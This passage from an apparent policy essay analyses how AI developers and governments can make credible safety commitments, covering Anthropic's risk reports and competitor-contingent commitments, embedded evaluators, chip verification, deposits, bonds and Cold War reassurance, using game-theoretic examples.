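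Writing the reports takes staff time, but the larger cost is probably what they reveal. Zvi Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the idea but, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August document, admitted to having been wrong, because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, "some of it rather alarming". Honest reports would cost a careless company more, because it would have more embarrassing information to disclose. That difference disappears if the careless company leaves out its worst problems, and Mowshowitz's favorable judgment assumed that Anthropic had not done so. Williams and Freund also value the reports but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

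Readers can easily see whether a report has appeared, but not whether it has become less candid. The policy reduces this problem by requiring each report to explain noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last one, so to drop a safeguard quietly, Anthropic would also have to leave the change out of its next report. Anthropic must give the full text to at least 200 employees, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it changed this because some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

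Outside reviewers can check the reasoning as well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with the first report that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. A reader who saw only the company's conclusion would not have known about that weakness. However, the policy requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated research.

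The company can also reduce the cost without missing a deadline, by publishing two reports a year instead of four. Anthropic lengthened a similar interval in October 2024, when it changed the time allowed between full rounds of model testing from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. The change may have improved the tests, but it also let the company run them half as often.

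The board could end the reports by changing the policy, after consulting the Trust. Anthropic would have to publish the new version by the day it took effect and record the change in its log. The lapse would therefore be public and dated, unlike the shortfall in OpenAI's computing pledge. But the policy sets no penalty for ending the reports, so any penalty would depend on how much Anthropic's audience cared.

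### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors who work inside a company can more easily notice what its reports leave out. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees' access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. In November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

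The comparison with banks is weakest on who can end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they have legal authority to be there, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors, and either company could decline to renew an agreement when it expires. The notice period is therefore as important as the access. A three-year agreement with no early exit would resemble the binding contract in the opening example of the four forms, while one the company could cancel with a month's notice would guarantee only a month. OpenAI also describes its agreements as a first phase, which leaves what comes next to a later decision.

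A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford to host a few assessors, so ending the agreement would save it little money. It might be tempted to end the agreement if the assessors were about to report a fault that would delay a major release, because removing them could then be worth far more than their salaries.

The main deterrent is publicity, since an organization that had lost its access could probably let the public know. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR works with both companies, so it depends less on either one and could compare how they treat it.

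A company is more likely to restrict its assessors than to expel them. It could agree with them on a narrower scope for the next model, or answer their questions more slowly. Assessors who hope to have their contracts renewed may not complain about each small restriction. Outsiders could notice these restrictions more easily if assessors stated every quarter whether they still had all the access they had been promised. A missing statement would then alert outsiders too.

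### Counting chips in data centers

CSET suggests two installment costs that governments could also use: continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. The second is attractive because chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, install cameras and return later to check that none are missing.

Such visits are costly for as long as they continue. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls on-site inspections effective but labor-intensive and recommends them for high-risk exports rather than routine use. Remote video is cheaper, but the operator could stage the scene or fake the footage with AI. A third method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of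 a second must be within about 150 kilometers of that server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

Automated checks replace most of the recurring cost with a sunk cost. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would install verification hardware in data centers and build a separate data center, trusted by both sides, to run computations without exposing secrets. Once the equipment worked, a government's willingness to keep running it would reveal little about its intentions, because doing so would cost little. The receiver would still benefit, because it would learn what the chips were doing and wouldn't have to infer intentions from the sender's spending. A system that is cheap to run is also more likely to survive a budget cut.

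When a government expels inspectors, other governments know immediately, as they did when North Korea ordered international nuclear inspectors to leave in December 2002. Smaller lapses, such as a broken camera that nobody replaces or a visit that the host keeps postponing, are easier to excuse. An agreement can guard against such lapses by setting a date for every count and treating a missed count as a breach, whatever the reason.

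A government could also bear every installment cost and still break its promise. It might admit inspectors to all its declared data centers while training a forbidden model at a hidden one. The receiver therefore also has to look for undeclared sites, perhaps by tracking chip sales or electricity use, and the costs the sender bears at declared sites do not reduce that work.

*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. It describes the prospects as much worse for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Chip accounting could thus help a government show that it is not training a forbidden model, but not that its drones wait for a human decision before firing.

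## Reducible costs: payments recovered by keeping one's word

A sender pays a reducible cost when it sends the signal, and later recovers some or all of the payment if it keeps its word. A government pays the same for inspectors' visits whether or not it cheats at a hidden site, whereas a reducible cost would leave an honest government better off than one that cheats. Quek, who defined reducible costs, originally called them "recoverable costs".

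The share of a payment that the sender can recover matters as much as the size of the payment. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to back a promise to have its next model tested, and would recover $70 million by keeping the promise. The other $30 million is sunk whether or not the developer keeps its promise, so only the $70 million gives it a reason to go through with the testing.

### Three ways to recover the cost

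When the signal is a deposit, a third party returns the money. Nobody repays a state for preparing for war, so the states in Quek's military examples recover the cost in other ways.

A state can pay part of the cost of a war in advance by buying fuel and ammunition during a crisis, which leaves it less to buy if fighting starts. The total cost of the war stays the same, but only money spent before the fighting can help to deter the opponent. Quek compares this to packing one's bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel.

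A state can also act in advance to reduce its losses in a future war. Bomb shelters do little to help an army win and are useless if peace holds, but if war comes they save lives, and the state recovers what it spent through smaller losses. On the day he announced the blockade of Cuba, Kennedy sent this kind of signal by also announcing the evacuation of American families from the Guantanamo naval base. Soviet intelligence later reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement on October 26, but he had also learned that American forces were on high alert, so it is hard to say how much the hospital order influenced him.

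The third way is political. A government that raises taxes to pay for defense loses support at once, but voters may credit it with foresight if war breaks out.

Some signals instead raise the cost of following through. A pause in AI training does this when it uses up a developer's lead.

### Fearon's game with a recovered share

Quek adapts Fearon's crisis game by letting a defender that fights recover a share *d* of its signal *m*. The defender gets *v* − *m* if nobody challenges it, −*m* if it backs down, and *pv* − *c* − *m* + *dm* if it fights. It therefore fights if *v*, its value for the territory, is at least (*c* − *dm*)/*p*.

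In the earlier example, the defender had an even chance of winning, war cost it 20, and the signal cost 10. If the defender can recover none of the signal's cost by fighting, its threshold for fighting is 40, as with any sunk cost. If it can recover half, the threshold falls to 30. If it can recover everything, the threshold falls to (20 − 10)/0.5 = 20, the same reduction that an audience cost of 10 produced.

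The two signals differ in what the defender pays when its threat works. If the challenger stays away, a president who vowed to fight pays nothing, while one who built shelters has spent 10 on shelters that nobody uses. The shelters helped to prevent a war, but the president would have recovered the money only if the war had happened.

That expense also makes bluffing less attractive. A defender with a value of 16 gained 3 on average from a false vow backed by an audience cost of 10, because it incurred that cost only when challenged. If it bluffs by building shelters instead, it spends 10 whether or not anyone challenges it, has an even chance of keeping the 16, and loses 2 on average. A fully recoverable signal of 10 is just large enough to deter every bluffer in this example.

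| | Sunk cost | Reducible cost, fully recovered | Tied-hands cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest signal that deters every bluffer | 20 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Average payoff for a defender with a value of 60 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Average payoff for all defenders | 13.5 | 24 | 28 |
| Chance of war | 30% | 40% | 43% |

Quek suggests that reducible costs may convey resolve with less added risk of war than tying hands. The example is consistent with this, though the difference is small. He expects the result to vary with the details of the model.

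### Why the form suits promises better

A developer that makes a promise plans to keep it and recover its payment, so an honest developer loses only the use of the money for a while. A state that makes a threat hopes never to carry it out, and if the threat succeeds, even an honest state doesn't get its payment back.

That loss can still be significant. If a company deposits $1 billion in an account that pays 4 percent a year and could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the deposit costs it $60 million a year. The company cannot recover this cost by keeping its word, so it is an installment cost attached to the deposit.

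In the earlier example of a promise, a rival's trust was worth 10 to a developer, and an audience penalty of 8 stopped a careless developer from breaking its word to gain another 6. A deposit of 8 has the same effect without an audience. As with the penalty, the rival can rely on the promise without learning whether the developer is careless.

Patell and Guest see this independence from an audience as the main advantage of reducible costs for a state that wants to reassure its adversaries. Quek adds that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain, so a sender that has already paid may become more determined to follow through. This effect is probably stronger in a single leader than in a company with a finance department.

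An honest sender can also lose its deposit through the receiver's mistakes. In Patell and Guest's model, a state does not get its deposit back if the rival attacks anyway. A careful sender would therefore want terms that return the money if the receiver does not keep its side of the bargain.

### Interpretability, standards and design

CSET gives three examples of reducible costs in AI: investment in more interpretable models, commitments to help develop AI investment standards, and alternate design principles for AI-enabled systems. Interpretability researchers study how AI systems reach their decisions and how to build systems whose decisions people can easily understand.

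To tell whether such spending is reducible, a receiver has to compare what the sender would earn back by keeping its promise with what it would earn back by breaking it. Suppose a developer promises to check every model for hidden flaws before release, and spends $100 million on interpretability tools. The tools bring in $50 million through better products whether or not the developer keeps its promise, so that part is an ordinary investment. They also make the promised checks $30 million cheaper. The developer saves that money only if it carries out the checks, so this part is a reducible cost in CSET's sense. The remaining $20 million is never recovered and is a sunk cost.

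The share of interpretability spending that pays off whether or not a developer keeps its word may be growing. *Intentional Design*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes using such tools during training to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. A careless developer would also want this control, so its spending on interpretability would tell outsiders little about whether it will check its models before releasing them. Outsiders rarely have the figures to separate spending on training from spending on checks.

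A company can recover the cost of working on a standard if the finished standard resembles what the company already does, because it will not have to change its practices to comply. It would lose this benefit if it later abandoned those practices. But a careless company can recover the cost just as well by arguing for a standard that requires very little, so the receiver should look at what the company proposed as well as whether it took part.

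Design choices can be better examples of reducible costs. Suppose an army promises to keep its drones under human control and pays extra for a lock that stops them from firing without a coded message from a human operator. If it keeps the promise, it avoids the cost of adding the lock later. If it breaks the promise, it has wasted the money and must also pay to remove the lock. The signal is strong if removal is expensive and weak if a software update would be enough. A rival would have to inspect the drones to know which is the case, and few armies would allow that.

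### Bonds and insurance for AI developers

Deposits are common in other industries. In the United States, a coal company must post a bond before it opens a surface mine, and regulators release the money in stages as the company restores the land. No leading AI developer appears to have posted a comparable bond against its safety promises, but researchers have proposed similar arrangements.

The closest example is the bond in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how the people affected by AI agents could help govern them. A company that deploys an agent posts a bond, and loses money from it if the agent causes verified harm while acting within its authorized limits. In return, the company can lose no more than the bond while the agent stays within those limits, but its liability has no cap if the agent exceeds them. The size of the bond also signals the company's type.

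A company forfeits this bond only if it causes harm, but it can break a promise without causing any. Suppose carelessness raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 percent to 3 percent. If the company forfeits a $100 million bond only after an accident, being careful saves it an expected $2 million a year. If it forfeited the bond for skipping the promised tests, and someone was sure to notice, running the tests would save it $100 million. A careful company can also lose a bond tied to harm through bad luck.

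Catastrophe bonds look similar to reducible costs but work differently. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting these bonds, which are used to insure against hurricanes and earthquakes, to AI. Investors put money into a fund held by a separate legal entity, and the AI developer pays them an annual premium. If a specified AI disaster occurs, the entity uses the fund to cover the damage. At the proposal's estimated premium of 10 to 14 percent of the fund, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

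The developer never puts up the fund, so it has no deposit to recover. Its premium is an installment cost, which by itself is little evidence of its intentions. A surcharge that would rise or fall with an independent rating of the developer's safety practices is more useful to a receiver. A developer that abandoned its promised safeguards would pay more from then on, if the raters noticed. But with premiums of around $10 million a year, even doubling them would hardly affect the decisions of a company with billions in revenue.

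### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the sender can keep using. The United States would house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and would train and run models on them remotely. If the United States broke its promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the United States could use the chips while they were there, it could leave them there indefinitely.

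The host would have to be independent enough to resist American pressure, and trustworthy enough not to seize the chips or steal the models running on them. Few countries would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. The host would also need physical control of the site, since a legal claim to a building full of American staff and equipment may be hard to enforce in a crisis. Even then, if the United States kept copies of its models at home, it would lose only the hardware.

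Companies may build data centers abroad for other reasons. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes how the need for electricity and grid connections could push a meaningful share of American AI infrastructure overseas. A rival could not treat this as evidence of restraint, because a government with aggressive plans might allow it too. The chips would still give the United States something to lose if the host was willing to seize them.

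Proposals for international agreements mostly leave chips in their owners' countries. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), large data centers would stay where they are, in private hands, while inspectors monitored them. This is easier to accept than sending chips abroad, but a government that expelled the inspectors would still have the chips. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty from the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that gathering chips into declared facilities would make them easier to destroy if a country persisted in violating the treaty. The chips would then work somewhat like a deposit that the country could lose by breaking its word, though other countries might have to attack the facilities to impose that loss.

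### When to return the deposit

A sender that knows when it will get its money back can behave well until then. Patell and Guest point out that the United States could wait for the repayment date and start a conflict the next day. Returning the money gradually only makes the problem arise sooner. Suppose a developer deposits 10, would gain 8 by breaking its commitment, and gets back 2 at the end of each year. After two years it has only 6 left to lose, which is less than it would gain from a breach.

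Chips held abroad avoid this problem because they need no return date, but they wear out and become obsolete. If $10 billion worth of chips loses a third of its value each year, the deposit is worth about $3 billion after three years. The owner would have to keep replacing chips to maintain the deposit's original value.

Another option is to set the repayment date well after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI capability. Patell and Guest think this would give adversaries a limited period of safety, in which they could negotiate a more lasting settlement or catch up. The parties would have to agree on how to measure that level. The United States could delay the start of the period by hiding its progress, though this would also delay the return of its money.

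A sender could also renew its deposit before the old one expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests something similar for AI chips that their owners could lock to a set of rules for a fixed time. If each party promised to renew its lock some time before it expired, a missed renewal would warn the others. Likewise, if a sender promised to renew its deposit a year before it expired, a missed renewal would give the receiver a year to rebuild its defenses while the sender still had money at stake.

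### How large it must be

A deposit of 10 deters a breach worth 8 but not one worth 80. The receiver therefore has to estimate the most the sender could gain from a breach before it gets the deposit back, which may be far more than it could gain today. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

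Even a huge loss may not be enough to change a government's behavior. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, but Russia did not withdraw its army to get them back. The case is an imperfect test because Russia had never offered those reserves as a pledge and may not have expected to lose them.

Companies are limited by what they can pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that once possible damages exceed a firm's ability to pay, the firm has no financial incentive to take more precautions, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. It adds that a firm in the AI race risks falling behind if it alone diverts capital to safety. A large cash deposit has the same drawback, because the company cannot spend that money on chips. A small, careful developer might be unable to raise a deposit that a rich, careless one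 could afford, even though both would get the money back by keeping their word.

### Who decides whether the sender kept its word

Neither the sender nor the receiver is a good judge of whether the sender kept its word, because the sender wants its money back and the receiver may prefer to see the sender punished. If the receiver also collects the forfeited deposit, it has a reason to allege breaches that never happened. Destroying the money or giving it to an unrelated cause removes that reason.

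The contract must also specify what happens if nobody can prove whether the developer complied. In the earlier example, outsiders had a 30 percent chance of discovering a breach worth 6 to the developer. If the custodian returns the deposit unless someone proves a breach, the deposit must be larger than 20 to deter the developer, since 30 percent of 20 is 6. If the custodian keeps the deposit until the developer proves that it complied, a deposit of 7 is enough, as long as the developer cannot fake the proof.

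That second rule puts honest senders at risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of failing to prove its compliance. A deposit of 7 costs it 0.35 on average, but a deposit of 200 would cost it 10, all that it gained from being trusted. Larger deposits therefore require more accurate judges.

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent for automatic penalties, United Nations sanctions would return if any participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions returned, but Iran, Russia and China disputed the Europeans' right to use it. A custodian holding a deposit would face the same sort of dispute and have to decide whose account to accept.

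*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns agreements between AI agents, suggests that a contract can include an automatic remedy if records can establish that a promise was broken. Otherwise the parties need more evidence or must knowingly accept the risk. A custodian could confirm from records that outside testers received a model 30 days before its release, but would have to judge whether the developer answered their questions honestly.

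A professional inspector could make some of these judgments for companies. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would license independent verifiers to assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks and governance are adequate. Such a verifier could also certify whether a developer had earned its deposit back. It would be more reliable if the developer did not choose it or pay it directly.

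### Taking the deposit back

A company usually cannot take money back from a custodian by force, but it can sue for it or ask its government to order the custodian to release it. The company might argue that its promise had become a threat to national security because foreign competitors were catching up. A custodian in another country would be harder to pressure, but the company's government could forbid the company from sending the money there.

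A state with a large lead in AI might be able to seize its deposit with the same capabilities it used to attack its rivals. Patell and Guest suggest that the custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. The state would then have to strike its rival and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. This protection works only if the custodian notices the attack in time, and it might not notice a covert cyberattack. The custodian must also be willing to destroy assets worth billions of dollars while a much stronger country threatens to retaliate.

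## Safety costs that fall when rivals adopt the same measure

A developer that posts a deposit gets it back by keeping its promise, whatever its competitors do. Many safeguards also have a cost that can fall later, but only if competitors adopt the same safeguard. If they don't, a developer can keep its promise for years and never recover the customers it lost to a less careful rival.

Suppose a safeguard makes an AI model slower and more likely to refuse requests. It costs a developer 4 to build and run, and another 16 in customers who leave for a rival that doesn't use it. If the rival adopts it too, those customers have no reason to leave, and the cost falls from 20 to 4. Each developer's choice depends on how much it privately values the safeguard.

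| Value of the safeguard to the developer | Result if it adopts alone | Result if its rival also adopts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +5 | +21 | Adopts it, alone if necessary |
| 10 | −10 | +6 | Adopts it only if matched |
| 2 | −18 | −2 | Prefers not to adopt it at all |

A developer that adopts the safeguard alone shows that it values the safeguard at more than 20. A promise to adopt it if the rival does shows much less, because all three developers can make that promise. The developer that values the safeguard at 2 loses nothing unless someone asks it to keep the promise.

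How much a developer's conditional promise reveals depends on how likely its rival is to adopt the safeguard. If making the promise earns a developer goodwill worth 1, and keeping it would cost the least careful developer 2, that developer will promise only if it thinks the chance of having to keep the promise is below one half. A receiver can therefore test the promise by adopting the safeguard itself.

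The promise may also help the rival decide to adopt the safeguard. A developer that values the safeguard at 10 would lose 10 by adopting it alone, but it can expect to at least break even by going first if it thinks the other is at least 62.5 percent likely to follow. A conditional promise that reveals little about its sender can still be useful if the receiver has other reasons to believe it.

All this assumes that either developer can drop the safeguard as soon as it sees that the other lacks it. If customers switch faster than that, a developer that does not adopt the safeguard while its rival does will gain the 16 that the rival loses. The developer that values the safeguard at 10 would then make 16 by breaking its promise and only 6 by keeping it, so even a fairly careful company would need a penalty of more than 10 to keep its promise.

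### Reassurance in steps

Governments faced the same problem in the Cold War, when each side was willing to disarm only if the other did. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a solution in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side would announce a small concession, invite the other to reciprocate, and make the concession on schedule without waiting for an answer. Each step had to be easy to verify and too small to endanger the country that took it. If the other side did so, larger steps would follow. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

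In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy's offer was conditional, but it began with American restraint, so the Soviet government did not have to act first.

Small concessions are safe, but an untrustworthy state may be willing to make them too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how large a first concession has to be to show that a state is trustworthy. In a simplified version, an untrustworthy state could gain 10 in total by exploiting the other side's trust over two rounds. If only 2 of that is at stake in the first round, it will cooperate, win the other side's trust, and take the remaining 8 in the second. If 6 is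 at stake in the first round, cooperating would mean giving up 6 to gain 4 later, so only a trustworthy state would do it.

The larger step is also riskier for an honest state. Suppose the state would lose 6 if the other side exploited its concession and gain 5 from lasting cooperation. It will go first only if it is at least 55 percent confident that the other side is trustworthy. If two honest states are both less confident than that, neither will go first.

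Kydd used the model to explain how the Cold War ended. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for the West to do the same. A Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

*Offsetting Uncertainty* (Haynes and Yoder, 2020) examines reassurance when each side doubts the other. An untrustworthy state wants to look trustworthy too, so its early cooperation may only be a way to gain more later. A concession reveals more if the sender had good reason to fear that the other side would exploit it, because a sender who is sure of a friendly response risks little by going first.

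Something like Osgood's first step took place among AI companies in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan in which Anthropic would start alone by giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Common safety standards among companies in democracies would come next, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said within a day that it would also give evaluators this access. OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right" and did not commit his company to anything.

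OpenAI's response shows that one company's example can influence another. It is weaker evidence that either company would match the other on a more expensive measure, because hosting a few evaluators costs companies of this size very little. In Kydd's terms, most of the stakes remained in later rounds.

Amodei thinks rivals often match Anthropic because they compete for staff. In his November essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the example, if the safeguard brought in recruits worth 12, adopting it alone would cost 8 instead of 20, and the developer that values it at 10 would no longer need to wait. If the recruits were worth 19, even the developer that values it at 2 would adopt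 it. The safeguard would then spread widely, and observers would learn almost nothing about a company from seeing it adopt the safeguard.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that some candidates may praise a safety practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

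### Escape clauses

A developer can also make its promise conditional by reserving the right to lower its safeguards if rivals don't have them. Anthropic's policy included such a clause from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

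The broader clause made all of Anthropic's safeguards conditional in principle, including the promise to pause that the company later removed, but it was in a footnote and easy to miss. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A receiver who had read the footnote would have known that the promise was weakest in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a pause would cost the most.

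In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

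OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than the one in Anthropic's second version, because outsiders can see a release but not whether a rival is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any change also gives audiences a chance to object. But the limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is weak. If its safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The test of overall risk may not prevent this, since the company can argue that the rival has already made the dangerous ability available.

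Governments also leave themselves room to drop a commitment if rivals don't match it. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the Pentagon would not let machines make the decision to kill. He also said that the Pentagon might face a competitor more willing to hand authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete. Work didn't say what would count as evidence of such a competitor, so a rival could not tell what it had to do to keep the American promise in force.

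### Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and introduced what it calls competitor-contingent commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Appendix A of the current version, 3.4, lists three. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace large teams of leading researchers, or greatly speed up their work, in fields that matter for international security.

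| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
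| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic promises to delay only when it would lose few customers by doing so, because its rivals are either far behind or equally careful. Its policy contains no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

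The second scenario is also hard to trigger because it requires every relevant competitor to be careful. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong argument, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five could make one. Even if they could, Anthropic would need strong evidence of it.

The third commitment is easier to trigger because it takes only one competitor. Williams and Freund call it a valuable addition and want other companies to copy it. It may make a rival more willing to go first, because the rival can expect Anthropic to follow. But the commitment exempts safeguards that cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival, and Anthropic estimates its own costs.

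These conditions became more pressing in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), an article co-written with a bot, quotes a November 10 share-sale filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic intends the threshold to reflect its definition of a highly capable model, so the first two scenarios may soon apply. This remains uncertain because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when it expected them. According to a document published the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, had not met the threshold.

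Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Appendix A probably does not require Anthropic to delay it. The leading American developers are so close in capability that it would be hard to show that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic did not change the triggers after the finding.

Yet Anthropic did slow down. Lotz reports that the six-week delay announced on November 30 was not a response to a security incident or a credible concern of one, and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic did this without saying that rivals had met any condition. That makes it better evidence of caution than anything in Appendix A, although Anthropic was newly listed and asking for legislation, so it also had other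 reasons to look careful.

### Starting high or starting low

Williams and Freund note that under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would lead to the same result if everyone knew exactly what rivals were doing, but they differ when the evidence is unclear.

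The earlier safeguard costs 4 if the rival matches it and 20 if not. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival has adopted it, and that strong evidence either way is available only 30 percent of the time. A developer that starts with the safeguard keeps it unless it can show that the rival lacks it, while one that starts without it adopts it only if it can show that the rival has it.

| | Start high | Start low |
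|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safeguard is in place | 85% | 15% |
| Average result for a developer that values it at 10 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Average result for a developer that values it at 2 | −7.3 | −0.3 |

If either promise earns goodwill worth 1, starting high is worthwhile for the developer that values the safeguard at 10 but not for the one that values it at 2, while starting low is worthwhile for both. Starting high is therefore the stronger signal, and it also leaves the safeguard in place far more often.

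But the more careful developer does better by starting low, because if it starts high it must keep paying 20 whenever it can't prove that its rival is careless. Starting high also gives a developer a strong incentive to decide that the evidence is good enough. Williams and Freund argue that the old escape clause would similarly have tempted Anthropic to claim that going ahead added little risk even when it added a lot.

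### Why rivals may never meet the condition

Two developers that each value the safeguard at 10 would both be better off by 6 if they adopted it together. If each promises only to match the other, both can keep their promises without adopting it. In September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies may struggle to agree.

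Companies could lower the cost of a safety measure by all adopting it on the same day, but competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Constantin reports that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, so companies could not get the same permission there.

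A government can get rival companies to commit to safety measures together. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because they all signed the same text, no company had to commit first. But each must still decide whether to keep its voluntary promise if another signer does not.

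The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. This condition protects each country from being bound while its rivals are not, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. An AI agreement that required every major developer to join before it took effect would likewise let the least careful developer block it.

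Companies that want to match each other must also find out what the others have done. Much of the evidence is confidential because they are rivals. Zinner reports that Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models from what METR could publish, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Competitors therefore lack some of the evidence they need to judge whether Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model. METR, which has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, could in principle confirm to each that the other had adopted a safeguard without revealing how it worked.

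Governments have sometimes gone ahead without such checks. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. They moved much faster than treaty negotiators could have, but they did not agree on any inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its side. An incident hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei says the White House has taken steps to establish, would have a similar weakness, because neither government could see which incidents the other had left out.

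The sender would still have discretion even with better evidence. Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead, whether its competitors' safety arguments are strong, and whether a safeguard would cost it about the same. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. Appendix A lets a company go ahead if it remains unconvinced that its rivals are careful, whereas the old escape clause required it to conclude that a rival was careless.

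### The case for an honest condition

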